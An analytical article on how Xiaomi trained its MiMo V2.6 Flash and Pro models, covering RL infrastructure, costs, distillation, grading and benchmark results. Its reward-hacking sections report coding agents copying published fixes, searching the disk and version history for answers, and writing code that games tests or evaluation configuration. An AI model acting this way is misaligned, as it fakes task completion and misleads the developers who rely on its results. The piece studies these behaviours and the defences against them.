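Asynchronous training can also distort the mix of tasks. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, says its agent rollouts take anywhere from seconds to hours, and warns that a system that accepts whatever finishes first will train on short, easy tasks early and on clusters of hard ones later. To prevent this, Xiaomi uses a scheduler that fixes how many groups each data source must contribute to a batch. It starts more rollouts from slow sources, and from those whose groups it often has to discard, so that quick tasks don't displace coding tasks with long test runs.

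### Why Xiaomi froze the router

Xiaomi's evidence for freezing the routers during RL comes from two Pro runs that differed only in whether the router could learn. Xiaomi measured how evenly one layer spread its work over 384 experts:

| Load on the experts in one Pro layer | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest expert, compared with the average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
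| Experts with less than a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

With a trainable router, more than 80 of the 384 experts were receiving almost no tokens after 20 steps. This imbalance slows training, because the experts are on different GPUs and the other GPUs must wait for the busiest one. It also wastes parameters.

To find the cause, Xiaomi took the model from step 20 and restored the router's original weights, changing nothing else. The load became almost completely even, and the benchmark scores stayed the same. The router's drift had therefore caused the imbalance, and the experts were undamaged. The unchanged scores also suggest that the imbalance had not yet made the model worse at its tasks, so the immediate benefit of freezing the router was a stable and efficient run.

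Xiaomi shows no such comparison for Flash. Flash has the same kind of router, so the same problem is plausible, but how fast it would have developed is unknown.

### What interrupted the run

Both runs stopped at least once during their 30 steps. Between steps 15 and 16, a failure in Kubernetes, the software that manages the machines, crashed the environments for Flash's cybersecurity tasks and forced a restart. Later, Flash's rollouts became so long that the machines preparing the data for a batch each ran out of main memory, even though Xiaomi had already spread the work across several of them.

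Pro had its own restart after step 14, when the network connection to the grader failed. Xiaomi also lists three kinds of failure in its account of the two runs:

- GPU memory developed errors that the hardware could detect but not repair.
- After a restart, short rollouts finished first and made the scheduler underestimate how long the rest would be. It then admitted too many at once and filled the memory set aside for the KV cache.
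- Some small portions of a batch sent more than 30 times the average load to one group of experts, and the GPU holding them ran out of memory.

The last of these happened although the load was fairly even across the full batch. Freezing the router keeps the long-term balance steady, but it can't stop a run of similar tokens from being routed to the same experts.

### What the RL run cost

Xiaomi's technical report rounds the cost of RL to $0.9 million for Flash and $2.6 million for Pro. Franzen puts them at about $850,000 and $2.62 million. Dividing Franzen's figures by 752,640 rollouts gives roughly $1.13 per rollout for Flash and $3.48 for Pro. Pro therefore cost about 3.1 times as much as Flash, close to the 2.8 ratio of their active parameters.

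For Pro, generating rollouts cost about $1.15 million (43.8% of the total), updating the model about $1.14 million (43.5%) and grading about $330,000 (12.7%).

Later steps cost more in both runs. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), written while Xiaomi was showing the training live, recorded $354,499 for Flash's first 17 steps, or about $21,000 a step. The remaining 13 must have cost an average of about $38,000. Pro's average rose from $67,000 over its first 12 steps to about $101,000 over its last 18.

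Longer rollouts account for some of this. Flash's first 17 steps averaged 2.4 billion tokens, below the range in the technical report, and the rollouts were still getting longer. The interruptions may also have raised the cost, if the dashboard's figure included idle GPUs.

爱范儿 reported that the dashboard showed about 426,000 samples for Flash at step 17, which matches 25,088 per step. The count therefore seems to include only rollouts that reached a training batch. Xiaomi also generated rollouts that it discarded, so the $1.13 figure is the cost of one usable rollout plus its share of the discarded ones.

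These sums cover the computing for one RL run per model. They leave out:

- pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning
- MOPD2 and the training of its teachers
- earlier RL experiments, the comparison runs on Pro's router and separate coding-only runs on Flash
- the construction and checking of the tasks, for which Xiaomi's agents made several trial attempts at each coding problem
- salaries and licensed data

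A laboratory building a model like Flash would have to pay for all of these. The $850,000 is a fair estimate of the cost only for a team that already has a model at the same starting point, a finished set of tasks and software that works at this scale.

### How much of the improvement came from RL

Xiaomi presents RL as the main source of V2.6's abilities. DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, can be used to test this claim because Xiaomi scored the model on it before, during and after the RL run. Each score averages three attempts at every task.

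| DeepSWE v1.1 score | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| V2.5-Pro, finished model | – | 19.0 |
| V2.6 at the start of RL | 48.7 | 58.4 |
| During RL (Flash at step 17, Pro at step 12) | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| End of RL | 65.7 | 72.6 |
| After MOPD2 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

RL raised Flash's DeepSWE score by 17.0 points and Pro's by 14.2, which are large gains for less than a week of training. Little else changed between the measurements before and after RL. DeepSWE was not among the training tasks, so the improvement extended beyond them.

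For Pro, though, most of the improvement came before RL. V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 after its own RL, while V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 before its RL run began and 72.6 at the end. The 39.4-point lead V2.6-Pro had before RL makes up nearly three-quarters of the final 53.6-point gap between the two models.

Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning are the most likely sources, since both trained the model on examples of agent work. Xiaomi published no DeepSWE scores between those stages, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. RL may also have helped indirectly, if models already trained with RL produced some of those examples.

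新智元 attributes the whole advance to a "post-training revolution" on an unchanged base. This fits the scores only if post-training includes everything after the base model. If it means the 30 RL steps alone, 新智元 credits them with about four times what they added to Pro.

The technical report gives no score for V2.5, so the same calculation can't be done for Flash. Flash scored 48.7 at the start of RL, already far above the 19.0 of the old flagship, V2.5-Pro, so much of Flash's improvement probably also came before RL. But V2.5 and V2.5-Pro are different models, and the size of the gain remains unknown.

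RL narrowed the gap between Flash and Pro from 9.7 points to 6.9. Flash gained 12.1 points in its first 17 steps but only 4.9 in the last 13. Each step also became more expensive, so the cost per point gained rose from about $29,000 to about $100,000. Pro improved at a roughly steady rate, gaining 5.3 points in its first 12 steps and 8.9 in the other 18. This suggests that Flash was closer than Pro to the limit of what it could learn from this set of tasks, but the comparison is rough because it relies on one mid-run score for each model, and scores moved up and down between checkpoints.

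Scores on the training tasks rose less. According to 新智元, the average pass rate rose by a relative 25% for Flash and 12% for Pro. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, would be a relative gain of 25%.

Xiaomi also tested whether what the model had learned was specific to particular harnesses. It trained the model with four small harnesses and evaluated it on three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average DeepSWE score on the three unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. Most of what the model learned about coding therefore seems to carry over to harnesses it did not train with. The written account doesn't name the model, though the starting and final scores are close to Flash's.

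### MOPD2

RL needs a score, and Xiaomi says some work is hard to score automatically, such as long game-development projects, scientific research and robot control. The company added a final training stage for such work, called Multi-Prefix Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD2).

Because the student learns from its own text, and not from text that a teacher wrote, it gets corrections to its own mistakes. The feedback is also much denser than in RL, where an attempt of 100,000 tokens may receive a single score. The procedure is as follows:

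1. **Xiaomi prepares the teachers.** For tasks with reliable checks, the teachers learn through mixed-task RL. For open-ended tasks, they learn from high-quality synthetic demonstrations.
2. **The student receives a starting point.** The student is the model from the end of RL. In fields with a suitable RL teacher, it can attempt a whole task from the beginning. Otherwise it starts partway through a stored trajectory, which may come from a teacher's rollout or from a demonstration.
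3. **The student writes.** If it started from a stored history, it writes only the next turn.
4. **The teacher for that field assesses the text.** It sees the same history and the student's words so far, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token.
5. **Training adjusts the student towards the teacher.** Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did become more probable, and the others less so.

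The stored histories are the "prefixes" in the name and the main addition to MOPD, the earlier method Xiaomi introduced with V2-Flash. A trajectory with 30 turns by the model yields 30 prefixes, each ending just before one of those turns. The student can therefore practise the thirtieth turn without first generating the other 29.

Prefixes also limit how far the student can drift from the demonstrations, because it starts from a sound history and stops after one turn. In a long task, small mistakes accumulate, and after many turns the student may reach a situation that never occurred in the demonstrations. A teacher trained only on those demonstrations may give poor guidance there.

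After MOPD2, Flash's DeepSWE score rose to its final 67.9 and Pro's fell slightly, which narrowed the gap to 4.0 points, less than half the gap before RL. Changes of a point or two are small compared with the movement between checkpoints during RL, so they are weak evidence that MOPD2 improves Flash's coding or harms Pro's. Xiaomi says the stage, whose main purpose was not coding, extended the models to fields without reliable scoring, but it gives no before-and-after results for game development, research or robotics.

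## Grading the training runs and preventing reward hacking

Xiaomi grades most of Flash's coding attempts by running tests on the finished code. A passing attempt earns a reward of 1, and a failing one earns 0. Tests use few resources and give consistent results, but they miss differences a developer would care about. A clean five-line repair and a sprawling rewrite earn the same reward if both pass, so RL reinforces them equally. The tests also don't show whether the model worked out the repair or copied it.

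Copying the answer is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the test or the environment instead of doing the task. RL strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so a trick that works occasionally can become a habit. Training scores then rise without the model getting better at the tasks.

### How a coding model can cheat

Many of the coding tasks come from old bugs in public software. Xiaomi restores the project to its state just before the fix, gives the model a description of the bug and tests the result. But the original fix is already public, and *MiMo-V2.6* includes five cases in which a model searched for it. In one, the model had to fix a problem with importing files on Windows in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It installed a newer release of pytest and read the corrected code there. In another, the model had to correct a misleading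 error message in Astropy, an astronomy library, and tried to download the project's current version of the file.

A working programmer might reasonably do either, but Xiaomi counts both as hacking because the task was to derive the repair from the bug description and the old code. Learning to look up answers doesn't help a model much with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has also found agents learning to exploit loopholes, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). The US standards agency NIST notes that an agent able to run code has many ways to find unintended solutions, and cites cases in which models modified the tests or the scoring code.

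### Checking the tests

Faulty tests produce unreliable rewards, so Xiaomi audited the coding tasks before using them. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent read the attempts, judged for itself whether each solution was correct and compared its verdict with the test result. A wrong solution that passed suggested that the tests were too loose, and a correct one that failed suggested that they were too strict or had malfunctioned. For tasks with a known fix, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to check that the results were stable.

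For office work, Xiaomi grades the agent against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it left unrelated files unchanged. A program checks some of the criteria, and a MiMo model from before RL judges others. For open-ended visual design, a grader compares the attempts with one another. When the task is to copy an existing design, the score depends mainly on how closely the result matches the original. For security tasks, a program checks that the model has triggered the intended flaw and not some other crash.

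### Grading code that passes

Xiaomi uses two methods to distinguish good passing code from bad. Groupwise Reward Synthesis (GRS) covers some of the coding tasks that the model usually solves. Before training, an agent studies several attempts at a task and writes two sets of criteria, one for the finished code and one for how the model worked. During training, a grader scores each new attempt against both sets:

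reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

If the scores run from 0 to 1, a passing attempt with 0.9 for its solution and 0.8 for its behaviour earns 0.72. One with 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.30. A failed attempt earns nothing, even if its code is tidy, because its test result is zero.

GRS lets the model learn to do easy tasks well, because the rewards differ even when every attempt in a group passes. Under pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns nothing from such a group.

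Groupwise Advantage Redistribution (GAR) covers the remaining coding tasks and works while training is under way. A grader examines all the attempts at one task side by side, including the failures, and ranks those that passed. It can read the full record of each attempt, inspect the code and run further tests. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, a separate paper from Xiaomi's team, list five criteria and their weights:

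- whether the approach suits the problem (30%)
- how precisely the code carries it out (25%)
- whether the change is as small as it can be (20%)
- whether it avoids side effects (15%)
- whether it follows the conventions of the existing code (10%)

The grader turns its ranking into a quality factor for each passing attempt. In the Flash configuration, the best of the strong solutions get a factor of 1 and other strong ones get 0.9. Middling solutions get 0.85 to 0.4, depending on rank. Poor solutions, including unrequested rewrites and code written specifically to get past a test, get 0.2.

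### A worked example of redistribution

In the earlier example, four of 16 attempts pass, with an advantage of 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. Suppose two of the passes are clean and two are sloppy, with factors of 1 and 0.5 respectively to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Original advantage | Quality factor | After the factor | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two clean passes | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
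| Each of two sloppy passes | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Each of 12 failures | −0.25 | – | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total for the four passes | 3 | – | 2.25 | 3 |
| Total for all 16 attempts | 0 | – | −0.75 | 0 |

The quality factors alone would cut the total positive advantage from 3 to 2.25, while the failures would still add up to −3. Training would then push the model away from its failures harder than towards its successes. GAR therefore multiplies all four passes by the same rescaling factor, 3 ÷ 2.25 = 4/3, which brings the total back to 3. The clean passes now count for more than they did before grading for quality, and the sloppy ones for less.

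Xiaomi caps the rescaling factor, at 1.5 for Flash, so that one good attempt in a poor group doesn't receive an extreme advantage. Suppose one pass has a factor of 1 and the other three have 0.2. Restoring the total would take a rescaling factor of 2.5. With the cap at 1.5, the passes' advantages add up to 1.8, against −3 for the failures. A final step, centring, subtracts the group average from each attempt's advantage so that the total returns to zero. The good pass ends up with an advantage of 1.2, each poor pass with 0.3 and each failure with −0.175.

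Before any of this, the grader looks for passing attempts that relied on a leaked or outside answer. If it confirms one, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group. In the first example, if one of the four passing attempts had copied its solution, its advantage would drop from 0.75 to about −0.19, and the other three would each start from about 0.81.

Xiaomi first used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the grader, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. It then trained a pre-RL version of Pro as its own grader, which cut the time to about 600 seconds. It used this grader to train both Flash and Pro. When the grader's output is unusable, training uses the original advantages instead, and any cheating in that group goes unpunished.

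### Length and faulty tool calls

Two smaller adjustments discourage waste and careless mistakes. The length penalty reduces the reward for a successful attempt, up to a fixed maximum, if the attempt is longer than a reference length taken from the successful attempts at the same task. For example, if the reference were 50,000 tokens and the penalty rose evenly to its maximum at 100,000, a successful attempt of 75,000 tokens would receive half the maximum penalty.

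The penalty never applies to failed attempts, or to tasks where too few attempts pass. The model can therefore explore at length on a hard task without losing reward. Xiaomi publishes the formula but not the settings it used.

A successful attempt can contain mistakes, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Rewarding the whole attempt would reinforce these mistakes, so Xiaomi gives the tokens in them no credit when the attempt succeeds and a heavier penalty when it fails.

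### What the grading did for Flash

Xiaomi tested GAR in a set of smaller runs on Flash, which used only coding tasks. Each step had 128 tasks with 16 attempts at each, about a twelfth of the main run's batch. Dong and colleagues compared a run with only pass-or-fail rewards, a run with the full method, and a run that applied the quality factors without restoring the total. The results on DeepSWE at step 28 were:

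| | Pass-or-fail only | Quality factors, no rescaling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Average turns per attempt | 132.3 | 143.5 | 111.6 |
| Average tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 236,000 | 172,900 |

Without grading, Flash's attempts quickly got longer and more of them hit the length limit. The pass rate was 58.5% at step 20, but then fell so fast that Xiaomi stopped the run at step 28. The graded run continued to step 52, with a best score of 63.4% at step 44. Its turn count stayed roughly level and its token count rose slowly. On SWE-bench Pro, where attempts are shorter, the ungraded run levelled off at about 59% and the graded run reached 62.5%.

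The 12-point gap at step 28 probably overstates the benefit of grading, because the ungraded run's score was collapsing at that point. The graded run's best DeepSWE score is about five points above the ungraded run's 58.5% at step 20. The ungraded run might also have partly recovered after step 28. Another unstable run, the one without rescaling, fell from 56.5% to 48.8% in two steps and had regained most of the loss by step 28.

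The experiment's set-up may also have made the collapse worse, because it averaged the loss over all tokens, without the task-by-task averaging that restrained length in the main run. Both runs in the comparison used this setting, so the grading did help under those conditions. It is unknown how badly the main run would have gone without the grading.

The run without rescaling gives good evidence for restoring the total positive advantage. Its entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 over 30 steps, compared with 0.36 to 0.51 under the full method. Its average training attempt grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100, compared with 69,900 with rescaling. Both runs used the same kind of quality factors, so the missing positive advantage probably caused the difference.

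Xiaomi also audited the code as a maintainer would, looking for changes that would cause trouble later. Under pressure to pass tests, models trained without online grading increasingly:

- caught errors and ignored them, which hides a fault instead of repairing it
- loosened the checks on incoming data
- added code for compatibility problems that might not exist
- exposed more of a program's internals to other software than the task called for
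- changed configuration to suit the evaluation

Models trained with grading tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. This matters to developers even when the benchmark score is the same, because someone has to review and maintain the code.

Dong and colleagues compared the graded and ungraded models on 30 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the attempts without knowing which model had produced them. It gave the graded model an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5 and the ungraded model 3.70. Among solutions that passed, the graded model's had an average win rate of 69.8%. The reviewer came from another company, but it used the same five criteria that training had rewarded, so some improvement was to be expected. Ratings from human developers would be a more independent check.

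All of these controlled runs used Flash. For Pro, Xiaomi has published results only from the large mixed-task run, which used grading, so it isn't clear whether a bigger model gains as much from it. The large runs don't isolate the effect of grading for Flash either. Dong and colleagues present the two models' final DeepSWE scores as the result of mixed-task RL with GAR, but *MiMo-V2.6* gives the same numbers as scores after MOPD2. The finished Flash scored 60.9 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the coding-only run's 62.5.

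### Xiaomi's defences against hacking

In early experiments, Xiaomi noticed that MiMo tended to hack its rewards, and the company began to correct this before RL. It collected cases of cheating and had the model reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrite the turn where it went wrong and continue properly. Xiaomi then used the corrected examples in mid-training. It says they improved the model's behaviour but gives no measurement.

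Xiaomi's next defence was to remove the answers. Building a project with the repair already in place can leave traces in logs, compiled files and caches, so Xiaomi deleted these. It kept the version history up to the task's starting point and removed everything later. It also restricted the environments' network access so that a model couldn't fetch a published fix, and told the model not to look for one.

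Xiaomi then used another agent to look for exploits in the cleaned environments. This "hack agent" started from known tricks and searched for new ones. It found many leaks that the cleaning had missed. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more leaks, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. This standard is demanding, but it depends on how well the agent searches. A model in RL makes hundreds of thousands of attempts and may find an exploit that the agent missed.

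Some outside evidence suggests that leaks remained. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. The post presumably concerns the roughly 3,000 software tasks that Xiaomi published, since outsiders can't inspect the rest. The published environments may not be identical to those used in the training run, and a model doesn't necessarily use every leak. Even so, a leak rate near two-thirds would be hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's account of the cleaning.

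### What "below 2%" measures

During the main run, Xiaomi regularly audited attempts and used what it found to close further gaps. It reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout RL for both Flash and Pro. If this is a share of all attempts, 2% would be about 500 per step.

The attempts in that count did little harm because the grader set their reward to zero. The harm comes from undetected hacks, which training reinforces. If the grader detected 80% of hacks and flagged 2% of attempts, another 0.5% of attempts would have contained hacks that kept their reward. If it detected only half, that figure would be 2%. Xiaomi hasn't published the grader's detection rate, so the true level of hacking could be close to the reported one or well above it.

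The definition is also narrow. The grader sets a reward to zero when an attempt depends on a leaked or outside answer. Code written to get past a test, which many researchers would also call reward hacking, counts as a poor solution and gets a quality factor of 0.2. Such an attempt can still end with a positive advantage, as in the capped example, and may therefore not be counted in the 2%.

The grader is a version of Pro from before RL, so its standard for what counts as legitimate may match that of the trained models, and it isn't updated as they find new tricks. But it has access to every command that an attempt ran, where downloading a repair leaves an obvious trace, and the detected share stayed low through 30 steps of training. This is reasonable evidence that blatant copying did not spread during the run, but subtler forms of cheating remain largely unmeasured.

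### Whether the released Flash cheats

Gui tested the released Flash and eight other models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried every task three times. Gui blocked network access, removed all later versions of the code and allowed the models only to read files and propose a plan. The test measured how often the models looked for an existing answer, although none was available.

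Flash looked for the answer in four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. In one, it tried to get the published fix over the network, then searched temporary storage and the rest of the disk. In another, it searched the project's version history for deleted material. Gui treats searches of the whole disk as the most serious kind because they go outside the project's version control. On a developer's own computer, they could also reach other projects and passwords.

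Seven of the other models showed at least one such pattern on one to nine of the same ten tasks, which puts Flash somewhere in the middle. Claude Opus 4.8 showed only one such pattern across all 20 tasks, a check of installed packages that Gui considers ordinary engineering for that job. Gui did not set out to rank the models and did not test Pro. The count combines three tries at each task, so Flash may have searched in anywhere from four to 12 of its 30 attempts.

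Gui chose tasks hard enough to make a model likely to look up existing fixes, so the rate on everyday work is probably lower. Gui also doesn't mention telling the model not to look them up, whereas Xiaomi's training tasks prohibited it. But the result shows that Xiaomi's corrective examples and rewards of zero for cheating didn't eliminate this behavior in Flash.

The source of the habit is less certain. Gui argues that models learn it in RL environments that leak answers. This is plausible for Flash, given the Vals AI post, but Gui tested only the finished model. Comparing Flash with its unreleased pre-RL version would show whether RL strengthened the habit or merely failed to remove it.

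For someone using Flash, the instructions may matter as much as the sandbox. Earlier audits of open models, which Gui cites, found that cutting off the network doesn't stop the attempts, but naming the forbidden sources in the prompt makes them less common. A company's private code usually has no published repair to find, but the same search could still take Flash outside the project folder and into unrelated files.

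## Benchmark results compared with Pro

Flash scores only slightly below Pro in most of Xiaomi's own tests. *MiMo-V2.6* gives results for both models on 11 non-security benchmarks, and Pro leads on all of them, by an average of 2.3 points. The few independent results suggest that Pro's overall lead is wider.

The table sorts Xiaomi's results by the gap between Flash and Pro. It also includes two leading closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores run from 0 to 100, except on GDPval-AA, which uses a rating scale.

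| Benchmark | Flash | Pro | Gap in points | Flash as a share of Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 26.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 0.8 | 98% | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| JobBench | 61.2 | 62.0 | 0.8 | 99% | 65.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo Visual Coding | 71.5 | 72.3 | 0.8 | 99% | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 80.8 | 82.0 | 1.2 | 99% | 83.4 | 83.0 |
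| MiMo Code Bench | 61.2 | 63.2 | 2.0 | 97% | 68.6 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 2.3 | 97% | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 73.6 | 76.9 | 3.3 | 96% | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 4.0 | 94% | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27.6 | 31.6 | 4.0 | 87% | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 6.1 | 83% | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| GDPval-AA 2.1 | – | 1673 | – | – | 1708 | 1588 |

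Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the 11 tests: ProgramBench, AutomationBench, JobBench and MiMo Code Bench. It beat Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench and MiMo Visual Coding. Its largest deficit was 20 points, against Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These comparisons are as of September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### What each benchmark asks of a model

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
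|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, so that the new version behaves like the original |
| AutomationBench | Carry out processes across several simulated online business services, finding the right commands and following company rules |
| JobBench | Complete workplace tasks that experts most want to hand over to an agent |
| MiMo Visual Coding | Build a website from a request, or write code that reproduces a reference image |
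| OSWorld-Verified | Operate real websites and desktop programs |
| MiMo Code Bench | Complete a varied set of coding tasks chosen by Xiaomi |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete complex tasks by typing commands in a terminal |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Complete long tasks that involve several applications and many kinds of tools |
| DeepSWE | Complete long software-development tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks with results that a grader can verify |
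| GDPval-AA | Produce professional work, such as reports, that graders compare for quality |

These benchmarks all test how well a model works as an agent, and none directly tests its factual knowledge or its reasoning about long documents.

### A worked example of a DeepSWE task

DeepSWE describes its tasks as original and long-horizon, meaning that each takes many steps. In an invented example, a command-line program downloads large files but has to start again from the beginning when the connection drops. The model must make the program resume where it stopped.

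1. The model reads the project and finds the code that opens connections, writes files and reports progress.
2. It runs the existing tests to check that the program works before it changes anything.
3. It rewrites the download code to keep the unfinished file, measure it and ask the server for only the missing part.
4. It looks for cases that could go wrong. Some servers ignore such a request and send the whole file again, and the file may have changed since the first attempt.
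5. It adds a command-line option, updates the help text, writes new tests and repairs anything its changes broke.
6. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished project.

If the model overlooked servers that send the whole file again, the program would append a complete copy to the partial one and ruin the download. The attempt would fail even though most of the work was sound. The score averages three attempts, so two passes and one failure would count as two-thirds.

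Flash scores 67.9 and Pro scores 71.9, so Pro passes four more times in every hundred attempts. These averages don't show whether Pro solves tasks that Flash never solves or solves the same tasks more reliably. If Flash can solve a task but sometimes fails, running it again may be enough, provided that someone notices the failure, but more attempts won't help with a task it can't solve.

### Points, ratios and chance

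Flash trails Pro by 4.0 points on both DeepSWE and Agents' Last Exam. Scores are much lower on Agents' Last Exam, so Pro's relative lead is larger there, at 14% compared with 6% on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Pro scores 21% higher than Flash.

The number of failures may matter more to someone who has to repair failed work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Flash fails 12.4% of the time and Pro 10.1%, a gap of 2.3 points that means Flash fails 23% more often. Small differences also build up when a project needs several tasks to succeed in a row. If five tasks of DeepSWE's difficulty all had to pass at the first attempt, and each result were independent, Flash would succeed 14% of the time and Pro 19%.

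Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Xiaomi gives no margins of error. A model that solves 70% of all tasks of a certain kind would usually score between 61 and 79 on a test of 100 such tasks, with one attempt at each. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard ones, and repeated attempts also help. Even so, a gap of 0.5 or 0.8 points on one test is weak evidence that Pro is better at that kind of work.

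Pro's lead on all 11 tests is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally good and each test were a separate coin toss, Pro would win all 11 once in 2,048 times. Pro is therefore almost certainly the better agent overall, although the size of its advantage on any one test is uncertain.

### Why some gaps are larger than others

Differences in test difficulty explain part of the pattern. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0 test the same kind of work, but 4.0 is much harder. On 2.1, Flash, Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 87 and 90, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. The gap between Flash and Pro grows from 2.3 points on 2.1 to 6.1 on 4.0. Opus 5 scores slightly below Pro on 2.1 but 14 points above it on 4.0. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists 2.1 among its legacy tests on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

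But difficulty alone can't explain the gaps, because Flash almost equals Pro on ProgramBench, which is also hard. Opus 5 scores 37.0 on that test, so there is plenty of room for a stronger model to score higher.

The gap may also shrink when a benchmark resembles the training tasks, because with enough practice a smaller model may learn a procedure almost as well as a larger one. For RL, Xiaomi built local imitations of business software, complete with files and databases, and had the models do professional work in them. AutomationBench is similar in form. Xiaomi also trained both models to design websites and reproduce images, the two kinds of work in MiMo Visual Coding.

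Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter research model provides some evidence for this. Xiaomi tested it on four of the same benchmarks before distillation, after distillation and after RL. The table compares the model with V2.5-Pro, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

| Benchmark | Original 9B | After distillation | After RL | V2.5-Pro | Gap between Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
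| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 65.2 | 2.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 3.3 |

With the new training, the 9B model scored higher than V2.5-Pro on AutomationBench and matched it on JobBench, the two tests here with the smallest gap between Flash and Pro. It remained well behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Toolathlon. Suitable training seems to make up for a model's smaller size more easily on some kinds of work, though four tests are too few to establish a rule.

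The near-tie on AutomationBench may therefore not extend to business processes that look very different from the training tasks, though Xiaomi did not necessarily train on the benchmark's own tasks.

Learning from the same teachers in MOPD2 could also have made Flash and Pro more alike, but Xiaomi doesn't say whether they had the same ones. The DeepSWE gap narrowed at that stage, but it had already narrowed during RL, before the teachers had any role.

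Training made far more difference than size in these tests. V2.5-Pro is as large as V2.6-Pro and much larger than Flash, but it scored only 1.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test where Flash trails V2.6-Pro by the most. Flash scored 28.8.

### The limits of Xiaomi's table

Xiaomi ran most of the tests itself, so it chose the benchmarks, harnesses and settings. It also tracked DeepSWE, AutomationBench and MiMo Visual Coding scores throughout reinforcement learning. A team that watches a score during training may favour choices that raise it, even if the model never trains on the test. Those three scores may therefore be slightly inflated for both models.

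MiMo Code Bench and MiMo Visual Coding are Xiaomi's own benchmarks, and outsiders can't check their tasks or grading. For the 9B model, Xiaomi used smaller versions of both, which it says have the same mix of tasks as the corresponding training sets. If the full versions do too, they show more about how well Flash performs on the kinds of work it was trained on than about how it handles unfamiliar work.

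Xiaomi ran the closed models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason for longer before they act. That usually helps their scores, so the comparison doesn't obviously put them at a disadvantage. But the setting may also make them slower and more expensive than in ordinary use. The technical report doesn't give the effort setting for Flash and Pro, or the harness each model used in the final tests.

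These problems affect the comparison with other companies' models more than the one between Flash and Pro, because Xiaomi built both in the same way and had no obvious reason to favour either. The bigger concern when comparing Flash with Pro is which tests are missing.

One missing result is Flash's score on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs. Graders compare two models' work on the same task, and a rating system like the one in chess turns the results into a score. On the usual version of that scale, Opus 5's 35-point lead over Pro means graders would prefer Opus 5's work about 55% of the time. Pro's 566-point lead over V2.5-Pro corresponds to about 96%.

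Xiaomi cites the public GDPval-AA leaderboard as it stood on 21 September, the day of the release. Flash's score is blank, probably because no result for it had been published by then. The comparison therefore lacks one of the best tests of office work, since GDPval-AA measures the quality of finished documents and not just whether they meet a list of requirements. Flash's results on JobBench and AutomationBench suggest that it would do well on GDPval-AA, but they are not a substitute for a score on that test.

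### Flash and Pro on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the firm's own test results, so a model that gains ten points on a test with a 10% weight gains one point on the index. For tests with chess-style ratings, the firm first subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so Pro's GDPval-AA rating of 1673 becomes about 59%.

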